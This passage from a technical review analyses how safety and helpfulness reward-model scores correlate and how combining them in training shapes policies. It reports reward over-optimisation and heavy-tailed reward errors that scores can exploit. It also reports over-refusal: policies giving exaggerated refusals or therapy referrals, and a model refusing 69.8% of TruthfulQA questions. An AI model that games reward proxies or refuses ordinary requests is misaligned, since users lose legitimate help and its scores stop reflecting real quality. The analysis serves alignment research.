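Perpendicular weights don't guarantee uncorrelated scores either. Suppose that $h$ has two independent features with variances 9 and 1, and that the weights are (1, 1) for helpfulness and (1, −1) for safety, which are perpendicular. The covariance of the scores is 9 − 1 = 8 and each score has variance 10, so the scores correlate at 0.8. The correlation is high because the first feature contributes 90% of the variance in both scores.

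This is a reason to be cautious about measurements of a reward model's internal geometry. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) presents a software library for examining reward models and tests it on two 8-billion-parameter models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM. The library extracts a direction inside each model for each of four qualities, including helpfulness and safety. The cosines between these directions, which are 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in Skywork and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM. No pair in either model counted as a conflict. But as the example shows, converting a cosine to a correlation requires accounting for how much the representation varies in each direction.

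The library also splits a reward into the contributions of 64 components, one attention block and one feed-forward block (MLP) for each of 32 layers. Because the head is linear, the contributions add up to the reward, apart from small terms for the input and a constant. Nadaf listed the ten largest contributors for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity pairs. Any two lists shared nine or ten components in Skywork and six to eight in ArmoRM. Two random lists of ten would share between one and two on average.

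Neither overlap measures whether a safety score and a helpfulness score rise together, because the lists describe different sets of test pairs, not separate scores. Skywork has only one head, so its overlap shows that the same components produce its single score whether the pair is about helpfulness or safety. ArmoRM has 19 separate objectives, but the library's default analysis averages their directions.

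Nadaf's main result is that a component can add a lot to the reward without being needed for it, so ranking components by contribution can mislead. He tested this on one preference pair per quality by swapping each component's activations between the better and worse answers and measuring the change in reward. The rank correlation between a component's contribution and the effect of swapping it averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For the helpfulness pair in Skywork, the last layer's feed-forward block contributed the most, but the first layer's feed-forward block had the largest causal effect.

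Nadaf attributes the mismatch to redundancy. Other paths can compensate for the loss of a late block, but nothing downstream can repair damage to an early one. The individual figures are rough because there is only one pair per quality, but they show that the top contributors to a score are not necessarily its causes. Two scores with the same top contributors may therefore depend on different parts of the network.

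A shared representation does limit the scores in one respect, because a head can only use information the backbone has kept. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, froze a range of reward models and trained small classifiers on each model's final representation to tell harmful answers from harmless ones and helpful answers from unhelpful ones. For UltraRM-13B, accuracy was 74.5% on helpfulness but only 54.5% on harmlessness. Llama 2 13B Chat, a chat model of the same size, scored 61.3% on helpfulness and 78.1% on harmlessness. RM-Gemma-2B, a much smaller reward model, also scored 54.5% on harmlessness, which suggests that both reward models' harmlessness classifiers were just predicting the more common label.

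A safety head added to a frozen backbone of this kind would have little information about harm, so it would have to rely on whatever helpfulness features correlate with safety. The two scores would then correlate too strongly, as in the example where both models learn only $F$. Reward training doesn't always have this effect. GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 90.9% on harmlessness and 71.1% on helpfulness, compared with 80.4% and 66.3% for the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. However, Huo and colleagues measured what a new classifier can extract, and a reward model's own head may not use that information.

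Sharing a backbone can also bring the measured correlation closer to the true one. Zhang and colleagues report that an overall-preference head and an attribute head both improve when they train on one backbone, even with different training pairs. Better training reduces the random error that pulls a score correlation towards zero.

Some developers try to keep unwanted features out of the quality score by scoring them separately. ODIN, for example, trains one reward function for quality and another for length. Zhang and colleagues tested it on prompts unlike its training data and found that separating out length wasn't enough to stop a policy from exploiting the reward model, so other features must have remained in the quality score.

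A developer could go further and penalise any correlation between the helpfulness and safety scores during training, but that would remove real agreement as well as spurious agreement. In the first example, where the judgements correlate at 0.5, the uncorrelated scores closest to the judgements would each correlate at 0.97 with their own judgement. Accuracy would drop from 100% to about 92% on both criteria, because the penalty would remove part of a feature that matters to both.

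### Averaging several reward models

Many developers train several reward models on the same data, called an ensemble, and average their scores. Averaging reduces the errors that differ from model to model but not the errors that all the models share, and two reward models with the same backbone are likely to share some.

Suppose that true helpfulness and true safety are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Each reward model adds an error with variance 1, half of which is shared by every model built on the same backbone, whichever criterion it was trained for. The scores from one helpfulness model and one safety model then correlate at 0.5 / 2 = 0.25. Averaging five models per criterion cuts the variance of the independent error to a fifth, which raises the correlation to 0.5 / 1.6 = 0.31. With a very large ensemble it approaches 0.33. The false correlation grows because averaging reduces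 the independent error but leaves the shared error unchanged.

Using a different backbone for each criterion would remove this shared error only if the backbone caused it. Tanwar and Atanasova found an error that persists across backbones. On XSTest's harmless requests, the harmlessness-only models preferred the refusal more than 90% of the time on average for all six backbones, which come from two unrelated families and had three training runs each. An ensemble of all eighteen models, which were all trained on Anthropic's red-teaming data, would almost certainly make the same mistake.

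### Separating the labels from the backbone

A single coefficient isn't enough to tell whether a correlation came from the data or the reward model. The table shows three situations that each produce a score correlation of 0.5.

| Correlation between the judgements | What the models add | Calculation | Score correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Nothing | 1 / 2 | 0.5 |
| 0 | A feature that raises both scores | (0 + 1) / (1 + 1) | 0.5 |
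| 0.8 | A feature that raises one score and lowers the other | (4 − 1) / (5 + 1) | 0.5 |

In the last row each judgement is $2F + U$, so the judgements have covariance 4 and variance 5. The added feature has variance 1 in both lower rows.

Separating these possibilities requires an experiment that varies the labels and the backbone independently. Researchers could take a large set of answer pairs with both helpfulness and safety preferences, such as PKU-SafeRLHF, and split it by prompt into two halves labelled by different raters. They would then train a helpfulness model and a safety model on each half, using each of two backbones from unrelated families. This gives eight models, or 24 with three training runs each.

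The four helpfulness models and four safety models form 16 possible pairs. Four pairs share both labels and backbone, four share only labels, four share only a backbone, and four share neither.

All the models score the same new answers, with several answers to each prompt, and the researchers compute the within-prompt correlation so that prompt offsets drop out. New raters judge the same answers, with different people for each criterion, and the researchers correct the resulting judgement correlation for rater error. Suppose that it comes out at 0.20 and the scores correlate as follows:

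| | Same backbone | Different backbones |
|---|---|---|
| Same labels | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Different labels | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Here, sharing a backbone adds 0.15 to the correlation and sharing labels adds 0.25. Models that share neither have the same correlation as the human raters, so nothing else is inflating it. The developer should pay for separate raters first and separate backbones second.

Other results would call for other remedies:

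- **All four cells are equally far above the human figure.** The models have learned a feature that is common to both halves of the data and both families of backbone, such as length. Changing raters or backbones won't help, and the developer has to control for the feature directly.
- **Only the top-left cell is too high.** The errors in the labels matter only when the two networks learn them in the same way, so separating either the labels or the backbones would be enough.
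- **All four cells are closer to zero than the human figure.** The models are probably noisy, and more data or a larger backbone should bring the scores nearer to the judgements.
- **The scores conflict where the human judgements don't.** Some feature is raising one score and lowering the other, as refusal wording seems to do.

Existing evidence covers parts of this design. The reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues belong in the top-left cell because both learned from the same answers and started from the same 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Their scatter plot of the two scores has no correlation coefficient, and no new raters judged the plotted answers on both criteria.

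Tanwar and Atanasova's specialised models belong in the bottom-left cell because the helpfulness and harmlessness labels come from different conversations. The paper reports accuracies, not score correlations, but the results for individual backbones put limits on how often the scores agreed. We can also use these results to examine the bottom-right cell by pairing a harmlessness-only model from one family with a helpfulness-only model from the other.

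On XSTest's harmful requests, the safety and helpfulness scores disagree on almost the same share of pairs, at least 87%, whether both scores use the same backbone or one uses the largest GPT-2 and the other the largest SmolLM2. Most of the conflict on refusals must therefore come from the labels.

The results differ on mathematical answers, where a reward model's preferences depend largely on its backbone because neither set of labels has much to do with maths. The two specialised GPT-2 Large models agreed on at least 52% of the pairs, while the two SmolLM2 models with 135 million parameters agreed on at most 29%, although both backbones were trained on the same two sets of labels.

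These comparisons still lack fresh human ratings of both safety and helpfulness. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) makes roughly the right kind of comparison for a single score. It compares human ratings of a trained policy's answers with the scores of two reward models. Starling-34B's scores followed the human ratings reasonably well, and GPT-J's followed them poorly. But the paper divides each test set into five groups and plots the group averages, which can line up well even if the scores of individual answers are mostly noise. A test of the two-score design would therefore have to keep the ratings of individual answers.

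One overall accuracy figure isn't enough to choose models for such a test. On Anthropic's test data, cleaned with GPT-4, GPT-J was right on 66% of the main helpfulness pairs but only 45% of the harmlessness pairs, which is worse than guessing. Starling-34B was right on 80% and 77%.

PKU-SafeRLHF already has the labels needed for the top-right cell, which has the same labels and different backbones. A team that has trained a helpfulness model and a safety model on that data could fill the cell by retraining one of them on a backbone from another family, then scoring the same answers.

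## What the correlation predicts when a model is trained on the scores

Developers measure the correlation between safety and helpfulness scores largely to predict how training will change a policy. If the two scores are positively correlated among the policy's answers to the same prompt before training, training on one score should at first raise the other. But some trade-off between the two goals remains, and long training can change the policy in ways the initial correlation didn't predict. Even if both scores rise, people may not find the answers safer or more useful.

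### Normally distributed scores

Training pays the policy for high scores and usually charges it for drifting from its starting point. The charge is based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained policy $\pi$ and the starting policy $\pi_0$:

$$D = E_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right].$$

It is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the policy favours answers that used to be unlikely. If the charge is $D/b$, the best possible policy has a simple form, which Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use to study why models learn to agree with users' false beliefs:

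$$\pi_b(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{bR(x,y)}}{Z_x}.$$

Here $R$ is the reward and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities for prompt $x$ add up to 1. If one answer scores a point above another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by $e^b$, so a larger $b$ means stronger optimization toward the reward.

For small $b$, the average of any quantity $g$ moves by about $b$ times its covariance with the reward. If $g$ and $R$ are jointly normal among the answers to a prompt, the rule is exact for every $b$:

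$$\text{change in the mean of } g = b\operatorname{Cov}(g, R), \qquad D = \tfrac12 b^2 \operatorname{Var}(R).$$

*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which studies how correcting one bias in a reward redirects training towards others, works with the same normal case.

Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 1 and a within-prompt correlation of $\rho$, and training continues until the divergence reaches 2. Training on helpfulness alone then requires $b = 2$, which raises helpfulness by 2 and changes safety by $2\rho$. Training on the equally weighted reward $H + S$, which has variance $2(1+\rho)$, raises each score by $\sqrt{2(1+\rho)}$.

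| Training reward | Helpfulness, $\rho = 0.7$ | Safety, $\rho = 0.7$ | Helpfulness, $\rho = -0.5$ | Safety, $\rho = -0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | +2.00 | +1.40 | +2.00 | −1.00 |
| Helpfulness plus half of safety | +1.93 | +1.72 | +1.73 | 0.00 |
| Equal weights | +1.84 | +1.84 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| Safety only | +1.40 | +2.00 | −1.00 | +2.00 |

Even at a correlation of 0.7 there is a small trade-off. Moving from helpfulness alone to equal weights lowers helpfulness by 0.16 and raises safety by 0.44. At −0.5, the same change lowers helpfulness by 1 and raises safety by 2. But helpfulness can still improve without reducing safety when the correlation is negative. Adding half of the safety score to the reward keeps safety at its level before training, and helpfulness ends up only 0.27 lower than with helpfulness alone.

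When training weights the two scores equally, both rise for any correlation above −1. Reported gains on both therefore don't show that the scores are positively correlated.

The normal case implies that the reward rises by $\sqrt{2D}$ standard deviations, where $D$ is the divergence. Bai and colleagues found that the reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence for much of training, and they guessed that this relationship might be an upper limit. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) proves a limit of this form, $\sqrt{2D}$ times a measure of spread, for scores whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

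### The pooled correlation gives the wrong forecast

In the earlier example with equal numbers of benign and harmful prompts, the pooled correlation was 0.7 and the within-prompt correlation was −0.5. A developer who used the pooled figure in the calculation would expect training on helpfulness alone to raise safety by 1.4, but safety would fall by 1.

The pooled correlation was high because benign prompts drew better scores on both criteria, but the policy can only choose among answers to the prompt it receives. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt doesn't change the trained policy, because it multiplies the numerator and $Z_x$ in the policy's formula by the same factor.

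Averaging the correlations of individual prompts can also mislead. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* proves that an objective's first movement depends on its within-prompt covariance with the reward, averaged over prompts. Prompts whose answers vary widely therefore count for more. Suppose that on nine prompts in ten the two scores correlate at +0.5 and each has a standard deviation of 0.5, while on the tenth they correlate at −0.8 with standard deviations of 2. The average correlation is +0.37, but the average covariance is

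$$0.9 \times 0.125 + 0.1 \times (-3.2) \approx -0.21,$$

so training on helpfulness lowers safety. Subtracting each prompt's average and then correlating what is left, as recommended earlier, gives −0.33, which has the right sign.

### Answers that are rare in the sample

If the scores are normally distributed, then after training on helpfulness to a divergence of only 2, the average answer has a higher helpfulness score than about 98% of answers before training. Bai and colleagues report that the divergence in their runs was typically below 100. At a divergence of 50, the normal formula would put the average answer 10 standard deviations above the starting point, too far out to appear in any practical sample from the starting policy. The forecast then depends on the assumption that the relation seen among ordinary answers also holds that far out.

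Shapira and colleagues prove that, for any distribution of scores, the covariance of the behaviour with $e^{bR}$ determines the outcome. The exponential weights the highest scores very heavily, so a few answers can reverse the outcome that the correlation predicts. Suppose that 90% of the answers to a prompt are safe and have a helpfulness score of 1, 9% are unsafe and useless, with a score of 0, and 1% are unsafe and detailed, with a score of 6. Safe answers average 1 and unsafe ones 0.6, so safety and helpfulness correlate at +0.21. Training on helpfulness then has the following effect.

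| Strength of training, $b$ | Divergence | Share of unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 9.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 16.4% |
| 1 | 2.2 | 62.8% |

During training, unsafe answers first become slightly rarer, as the correlation predicts, and then become the majority. A developer who samples 16 answers has an 85% chance of seeing none of the detailed unsafe ones. Measuring the correlation again as the policy changes addresses this problem, because the sample then includes new answers.

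*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* tracked within-prompt covariances throughout training for objectives such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. Forecasts based on them were right only some of the time. On an instruction-following test, the helpfulness score's average covariance with the reward was barely above zero, and it was negative for 42% of prompts. Helpfulness ended 0.04 lower on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between runs, close to the forecast of no change.

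On a summarisation task, by contrast, the score for covering the source text fell from 0.241 to 0.054 as the summaries shortened from 44 tokens to about 4, although the covariance was negative for only about 2% of prompts. The outcome also depended on the model. Of the 19 runs on mathematics problems in which accuracy fell while another objective improved, 18 used the two Qwen2.5 models. Under the same procedure, most methods improved all three objectives on Qwen3-1.7B.

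### Shared error under training

So far the forecasts concern scores. What people think of the answers can move differently, and shared error makes the difference larger.

Suppose each score is the sum of a judgement and an error that both scores share, and each part has a variance of 0.5. The two judgements are uncorrelated, so the score correlation of 0.5 comes entirely from the error. Training on the helpfulness score to a divergence of 2 raises that score by 2 and the safety score by 1, but judged helpfulness rises by only 1 and judged safety doesn't change.

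Adding the safety score to the reward increases the share of the gain that is error, because the shared error then enters the sum twice. With equal weights, both scores rise by 1.73 but both judgements rise by only 0.58, so two-thirds of each gain is error. Without the safety score, half of the helpfulness gain is error.

The judgements at least improve in this example, but they may not if the error has heavy tails. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that adds 1,000 points to both scores without changing the answer's quality. If such answers rise to 10% of the total, both average scores increase by about 100 points, while the KL divergence is only 0.6. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed errors in the reward.

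Training on a score can give bad results even when the score correlates well with the judgement it stands for. In a traffic control example from *Correlated Proxies* (2024), higher average speed goes with shorter commutes under typical human driving, but a policy trained on average speed did worse on the true objective than human drivers.

Bai and colleagues looked for such errors by splitting their preference data in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They trained policies on one model's scores and checked them with the other's. The scores agreed at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the model used for training gave clearly higher scores. This test detects errors that only one of the models makes. As Bai and colleagues note, both models may fail in the same way, and their scores would then still agree while the answers got worse. They also had crowdworkers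 compare answers from different stages of training, and the workers' preferences did not match the gains implied by the scores.

### Over-optimised harmlessness

At an earlier stage of the same project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated replies to any remotely sensitive question. These policies told users who expressed the slightest displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. Their scores on red-teaming prompts had reached the upper tail of the scores in the harmlessness data, but their scores on helpfulness prompts were still in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

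Bai and colleagues think harmlessness was easier to learn than helpfulness. A bare refusal was often enough on red-teaming prompts, so the policy only had to recognise harmful requests, whereas helpfulness requires knowledge. They would have preferred a policy that explained why a request was harmful and perhaps talked the user out of it.

This is a poor test of the correlation forecast in one way, because the two curves show scores on two kinds of prompt, not two scores for the same answers. But it does show a second weakness of the normal case. The formula treats each prompt separately, which implies that training on red-teaming prompts shouldn't change how the policy answers someone who has had a bad day. A real policy uses the same weights for every prompt, and the caution it learned on red-teaming prompts spread to ordinary ones. A correlation measured on only one kind of prompt could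 not have predicted that.

Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. In crowdworkers' comparisons, the later policies trained on both kinds of data were very helpful, and much less harmful than policies trained on helpfulness alone.

### Correlation across trained policies

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tested how training affects agents, which use tools as well as write answers. It used tasks from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Many of the tasks are legitimate requests with a hidden risk. In one, the user asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose but doesn't specify the new dose. Before training, one model guessed a dose and entered it, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety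 and 2 for helpfulness.

Plaut collected 3,888 attempts from 27 models and had two language models score each for safety and helpfulness. He then trained four open-weight models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on preference pairs built from these scores. He used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which changes the policy directly from the pairs, without a separate reward model. He trained some models on safety, some on helpfulness, some on one and then the other, and some on the average of the two. The evaluator that had not supplied a model's training data then scored that model.

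Among the attempts used for training, safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated, with an $R^2$ of 0.01. Across the trained models, the changes in the two scores had a strong negative correlation of about −0.88, with an $R^2$ of 0.77. The result of training on both at once fell on the same line. If the near-zero correlation had been the right input, the calculation for normally distributed scores would have predicted that helpfulness training wouldn't reduce safety and that joint training would improve both.

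The pooled correlation was probably the wrong input for the forecast. It combines 144 tasks and 27 models, and more capable models may do better on both criteria, which could hide a conflict within each model's own attempts. The forecast should use the covariance between the two scores across attempts at the same task by the model about to be trained, which Plaut does not report.

A negative correlation across policies is also weaker evidence of conflict than it looks. In the first table above, the four policies trained on scores that correlate at +0.7 have gains in safety and helpfulness that correlate at −0.82, because they all moved the same distance from the start but in different directions. Varying the amount of training at fixed weights would produce a positive correlation from the same scores. The stronger evidence of conflict in Plaut's data is that models that gained on one score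 tended to lose on the other, whereas every policy in the table gains on both.

Joint training may have failed partly because of how Plaut built the pairs. He kept a pair only if the average scores differed by at least 2 points out of 3, so the rejected attempt had to average 1 or less. A total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, which averages 1.5. An unsafe completion scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, which averages 1.5 to 2. Neither can be the rejected attempt, so the joint data never taught a model that gathering information before acting, which typically earns full marks on both criteria, is better than refusing or acting without it. An unsafe completion that averages 2 could even be the preferred attempt. There were also far fewer joint pairs, 2,093 and 3,580 for the two evaluators against 10,000 to 13,000 for each single criterion, and Plaut accepts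 that this may explain the result.

Training order mattered less than one might expect. Models trained on safety and then helpfulness kept 84% of their safety gains, and models trained in the reverse order ended close to those trained on safety alone. Under the formula for the trained policy, order should not matter, because multiplying by $e^{bS}$ and then $e^{bH}$ gives the same result either way. So safety training may have had a stronger effect than helpfulness training. Plaut has not ruled out that his helpfulness training was ineffective, and his experiments cover only one benchmark and one training method.

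### Reports of gains on both scores

Several papers report policies that improve on both criteria. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) trains on the reward and cost models of Dai and colleagues and reports high scores on both criteria on two public datasets. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, trains one policy for helpfulness and another for harmlessness with DPO, averages their weights, and then moves the weights further in the directions the two rounds of training took. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, averaged over five sets of prompts, with the cost's sign flipped so that higher is safer.

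| Policy | Helpfulness score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.97 | 10.41 |
| Trained on helpfulness | 5.25 | 11.11 |
| Trained on harmlessness | 4.10 | 12.30 |
| Trained on pairs where one answer is better on both | 4.86 | 11.52 |
| Liu's method | 13.70 | 12.71 |

Training on safety or helpfulness alone usually raised both scores, as a positive within-prompt covariance predicts. But on Anthropic's prompts, a Gemma model trained on helpfulness scored slightly lower on both.

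Liu's evidence on safety is weaker than it seems. The model was already about 10 points on the safe side of the cost model's zero line before any preference training. The exact distance from that line means little, so moving two points further doesn't necessarily mean fewer harmful answers. The helpfulness score is also suspect because it is more than twice that of any other policy in the table, which could be a real improvement or the sort of over-optimisation that Bai and colleagues saw. The reward and cost models were also released with BeaverTails, the dataset that supplied Liu's training pairs, so any bias in those labels may raise the scores without improving the answers.

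Takakura, Wachi and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO*, report a better combination of helpfulness and harmlessness, as scored by larger reward models than those used in training. The gain appears only when the policy writes several answers and a reward model picks the best. Otherwise, their method does no better than ordinary training on a weighted sum.

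They illustrate the idea with answers represented by a number $y$ between 0 and 1 and two rewards, $1 - y^2$ and $1 - (1-y)^2$. Ordinary training with equal weights always gives 0.5, a mediocre answer on both. Their method spreads answers towards both ends, so that a selector can find a good one for whichever reward it uses. If $y$ is uniformly distributed, the two rewards correlate at −0.88. The method does not remove this conflict, since each reward still gives its high score to a different answer.

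The prompts probably explain much of the disagreement between these results and Plaut's. Most of Liu's prompt sets are largely ordinary instructions, where a clearer and more complete answer can be both safer and more helpful. ToolEmu's tasks were written to contain risks, so acting at once is often unsafe. Liu also began with models that had only learned to follow instructions, which left a lot of room to improve on helpfulness, while Plaut's four models had already been through their developers' preference training. Scoring Liu's policies with evaluators that weren't used to train them, as Plaut did with his, would show how much of the remaining difference comes from the reward models.

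## Ways of combining the two scores in training

A policy trains on one number per answer, so a developer with a safety score and a helpfulness score needs a rule for combining them. The main rules are a weighted sum, a gate that switches between the scores, a constraint on one of them, and a product. The correlation between the scores affects each rule differently.

A weighted sum depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so adding an arbitrary constant to all the scores for that prompt has no effect. The other rules compare a score with a fixed value or multiply the two scores, so adding a constant can change which answers they favour.

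### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives helpfulness a weight $w$ and safety a weight $1-w$, so the reward is $R = wH + (1-w)S$. If both scores have a variance of 1 and correlate at $\rho$, the correlation between the total and helpfulness is

$$\operatorname{Corr}(R,H) = \frac{w + (1-w)\rho}{\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho}}.$$

For normally distributed scores, the helpfulness gained from a given amount of training is proportional to this correlation.

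| Weight on helpfulness | Scores correlate at 0.9 | Scores uncorrelated | Scores correlate at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.24 | −0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

If the safety and helpfulness scores have a correlation of 0.9, raising the helpfulness weight from 0.2 to 0.8 changes almost nothing. If their correlation is −0.5, the same change raises the correlation between the combined score and the helpfulness score from −0.28 to 0.97, and a policy trained with the lower weight becomes less helpful than it was before training. At −0.5, both scores rise only if the helpfulness weight is between one third and two thirds. At −0.9, that range shrinks to between 0.47 and 0.53.

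The weights match the two scores' relative influence only if the scores have the same spread. If safety scores have three times the standard deviation of helpfulness scores, equal weights are equivalent to a helpfulness weight of 0.25 on scores with equal spread, which is too low for helpfulness to rise at a correlation of −0.5. Safety scores also bunch together as the policy becomes safer, so the safety term has less influence on which answers score highest.

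A safety score that rewards refusal can dominate a weighted sum of the two scores. On Meta's harmless dessert question, the more cautious answers gained about 0.42 on safety and lost 0.11 on helpfulness. If the weights sum to 1, the weighted sum ranks the refusal higher unless the helpfulness weight exceeds 0.42 / 0.53, or 0.79. Raising the weight that far for every prompt would weaken safety on the prompts where it matters. One remedy is to stop rewarding extra safety once an answer is safe enough, as a gate or a constraint roughly does.

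Reweighting the two scores doesn't reduce an error they share, because that error enters the total in full whatever the weights. Reducing it requires changing the scores themselves, for example by training the safety model on labels from raters who didn't label the helpfulness data.

Some methods weight helpfulness and harmlessness after training. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train one copy of a model to prefer helpful answers and another to prefer unhelpful ones, then subtract the second copy's weights from the first's. They do the same for harmlessness, multiply each difference by an adjustable coefficient, and add both to the starting model's weights.

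In one of their experiments, both scores rose while the answers became less useful. With DPO, their version of Llama 3.1 8B refused 10.1% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that seldom call for a refusal. When they used reinforcement learning on reward scores instead, the helpfulness score rose from 2.00 to 2.47 and the harmlessness score from 3.25 to 5.93, but the model refused 69.8% of the questions. A third of the prompts behind the helpfulness score came from TruthfulQA, so the helpfulness model evidently did not penalise these refusals enough to offset the gains elsewhere.

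### The gate in Llama 2

Meta used a gate when it trained Llama 2 with reinforcement learning. It had flagged the prompts in its dataset that might draw unsafe answers. If $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ the helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, the combined score is

$$R_c = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt is flagged or } R_s < 0.15,\\ R_h & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Meta then reversed the sigmoid that had put the scores between 0 and 1, and rescaled the results to a common mean and spread to balance them against the penalty for drifting from the starting policy.

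With a gate, each answer earns credit for only one quality, and the correlation determines how the other changes. On flagged prompts the policy trains on safety alone. If the scores are normally distributed, helpfulness would fall by one standard deviation at a divergence of 2 and a correlation of −0.5. On unflagged prompts, where the policy trains on helpfulness, safety would fall by the same amount until answers started to score below 0.15 on safety. A developer therefore needs to measure the correlation separately on flagged and unflagged prompts.

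Meta chose a threshold of 0.15 because it had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55 on Meta's safety test set. This means 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, but 45% of the unsafe answers scored above it. Those missed answers still receive their safety score if the prompt is flagged, but otherwise they receive their helpfulness score, which may be high.

The precision also depends on how common unsafe answers are. In Meta's safety preference data, 18% of pairs had one safe and one unsafe answer and 35% had two unsafe answers, so about 44% of answers were unsafe. If the test set had the same mix, the threshold wrongly caught about 5% of the safe answers. If it caught the same shares of safe and unsafe answers on ordinary prompts, where perhaps 1% of answers are unsafe, nine in ten of the answers below the threshold would be safe. The true figure is probably lower, since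 safe answers to ordinary questions should score higher than safe answers to adversarial ones. But the published precision doesn't apply to unflagged prompts, the only ones where the threshold has any effect.

The gate also puts scores from two different models on one scale. Meta's refusal of the pizza invitation scored 0.70 for safety and 0.04 for helpfulness. On an unflagged prompt, that refusal would receive its helpfulness score of 0.04, while an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.10 would receive 0.10, a higher reward. Subtracting a constant from every safety score below the threshold would fix this.

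Shared error is most harmful near the threshold. Suppose a polite tone adds 0.10 to both scores of an unsafe answer to an unflagged prompt, raising its safety score from 0.10 to 0.20 and its helpfulness score from 0.70 to 0.80. The answer now passes the threshold, so its combined score jumps from 0.10 to 0.80, whereas an equally weighted average would rise by only 0.10. A higher threshold would catch more of these answers but also cause more false alarms. Meta collected new preference data from the latest version of the policy before each round to keep the reward models accurate on its current answers.

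If the safety model favours refusals, the policy learns to refuse on flagged prompts, because no helpfulness score offsets that preference. Meta partly addressed this by making helpfulness data 10% of the safety model's training mixture. Meta found this data especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, where the better answer is often the more helpful one.

### A constraint and its multiplier

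A constraint sets a safety standard and maximises helpfulness among the policies that meet it. Dai and colleagues first write the standard as a limit on every answer, then relax it to a limit on the average, because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about every possible answer. With $R$ the helpfulness reward, $C$ the cost and $d$ a constant that sets the limit, the problem is

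$$\text{maximise } J_R = E[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C = E[C] + d \le 0.$$

A Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, a penalty weight that changes during training, turns this into a single training signal. Each cycle has four steps.

1. The policy answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers.
2. A moving average of the costs gives an estimate of $J_C$, which is positive if the policy is over the limit.
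3. The multiplier changes according to $\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha\lambda J_C$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
4. The policy trains on $(R - \lambda C)/(1+\lambda)$. Dividing by $1+\lambda$ keeps a large multiplier from also making the training signal larger.

Suppose the multiplier $\lambda$ is 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.04. If the average cost is 2 above the limit, $\lambda$ rises to 1.08, and if the cost is 2 below, $\lambda$ falls to 0.92. Because the step is proportional to $\lambda$, a small multiplier recovers slowly. With the cost 2 above the limit, going from 0.1 back to 1 takes more than 100 updates, so a policy that becomes unsafe late in training may stay unsafe for a while.

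Dai and colleagues set the limit on average cost at 0 in their first round of training and lowered it to −3 in the next two, which added a margin of safety.

The multiplier settles at a level that depends on the correlation, but training does not require measuring the correlation. The table shows the normal-score calculation for a policy that is trained to a divergence of 2 and must raise its safety score by at least one standard deviation.

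| Score correlation | Multiplier needed | Helpfulness gain | Safety gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.7 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 0.58 | 1.73 | 1.00 |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −0.8 | 1.15 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

At +0.7 the constraint costs nothing, because training on helpfulness alone already meets it.

Dai and colleagues compared their method with fixed weights by training policies on $R - \nu C$ with $\nu$ set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. GPT-4 judged the answers against those of the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The two lowest and three highest weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced results, but smaller gains than the multiplier did.

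A conflict between the scores would produce this pattern. With equal spreads and a correlation of −0.5, both qualities improve only for weights between 0.5 and 2. But the theory doesn't explain why an adjustable weight beats the best fixed one. In the idealised case, the policy that solves the constrained problem also solves the weighted-sum problem with $\nu$ set to the final multiplier. The advantage may come from gaps between the seven weights, changes in the weight during training, or noise in the GPT-4 verdicts.

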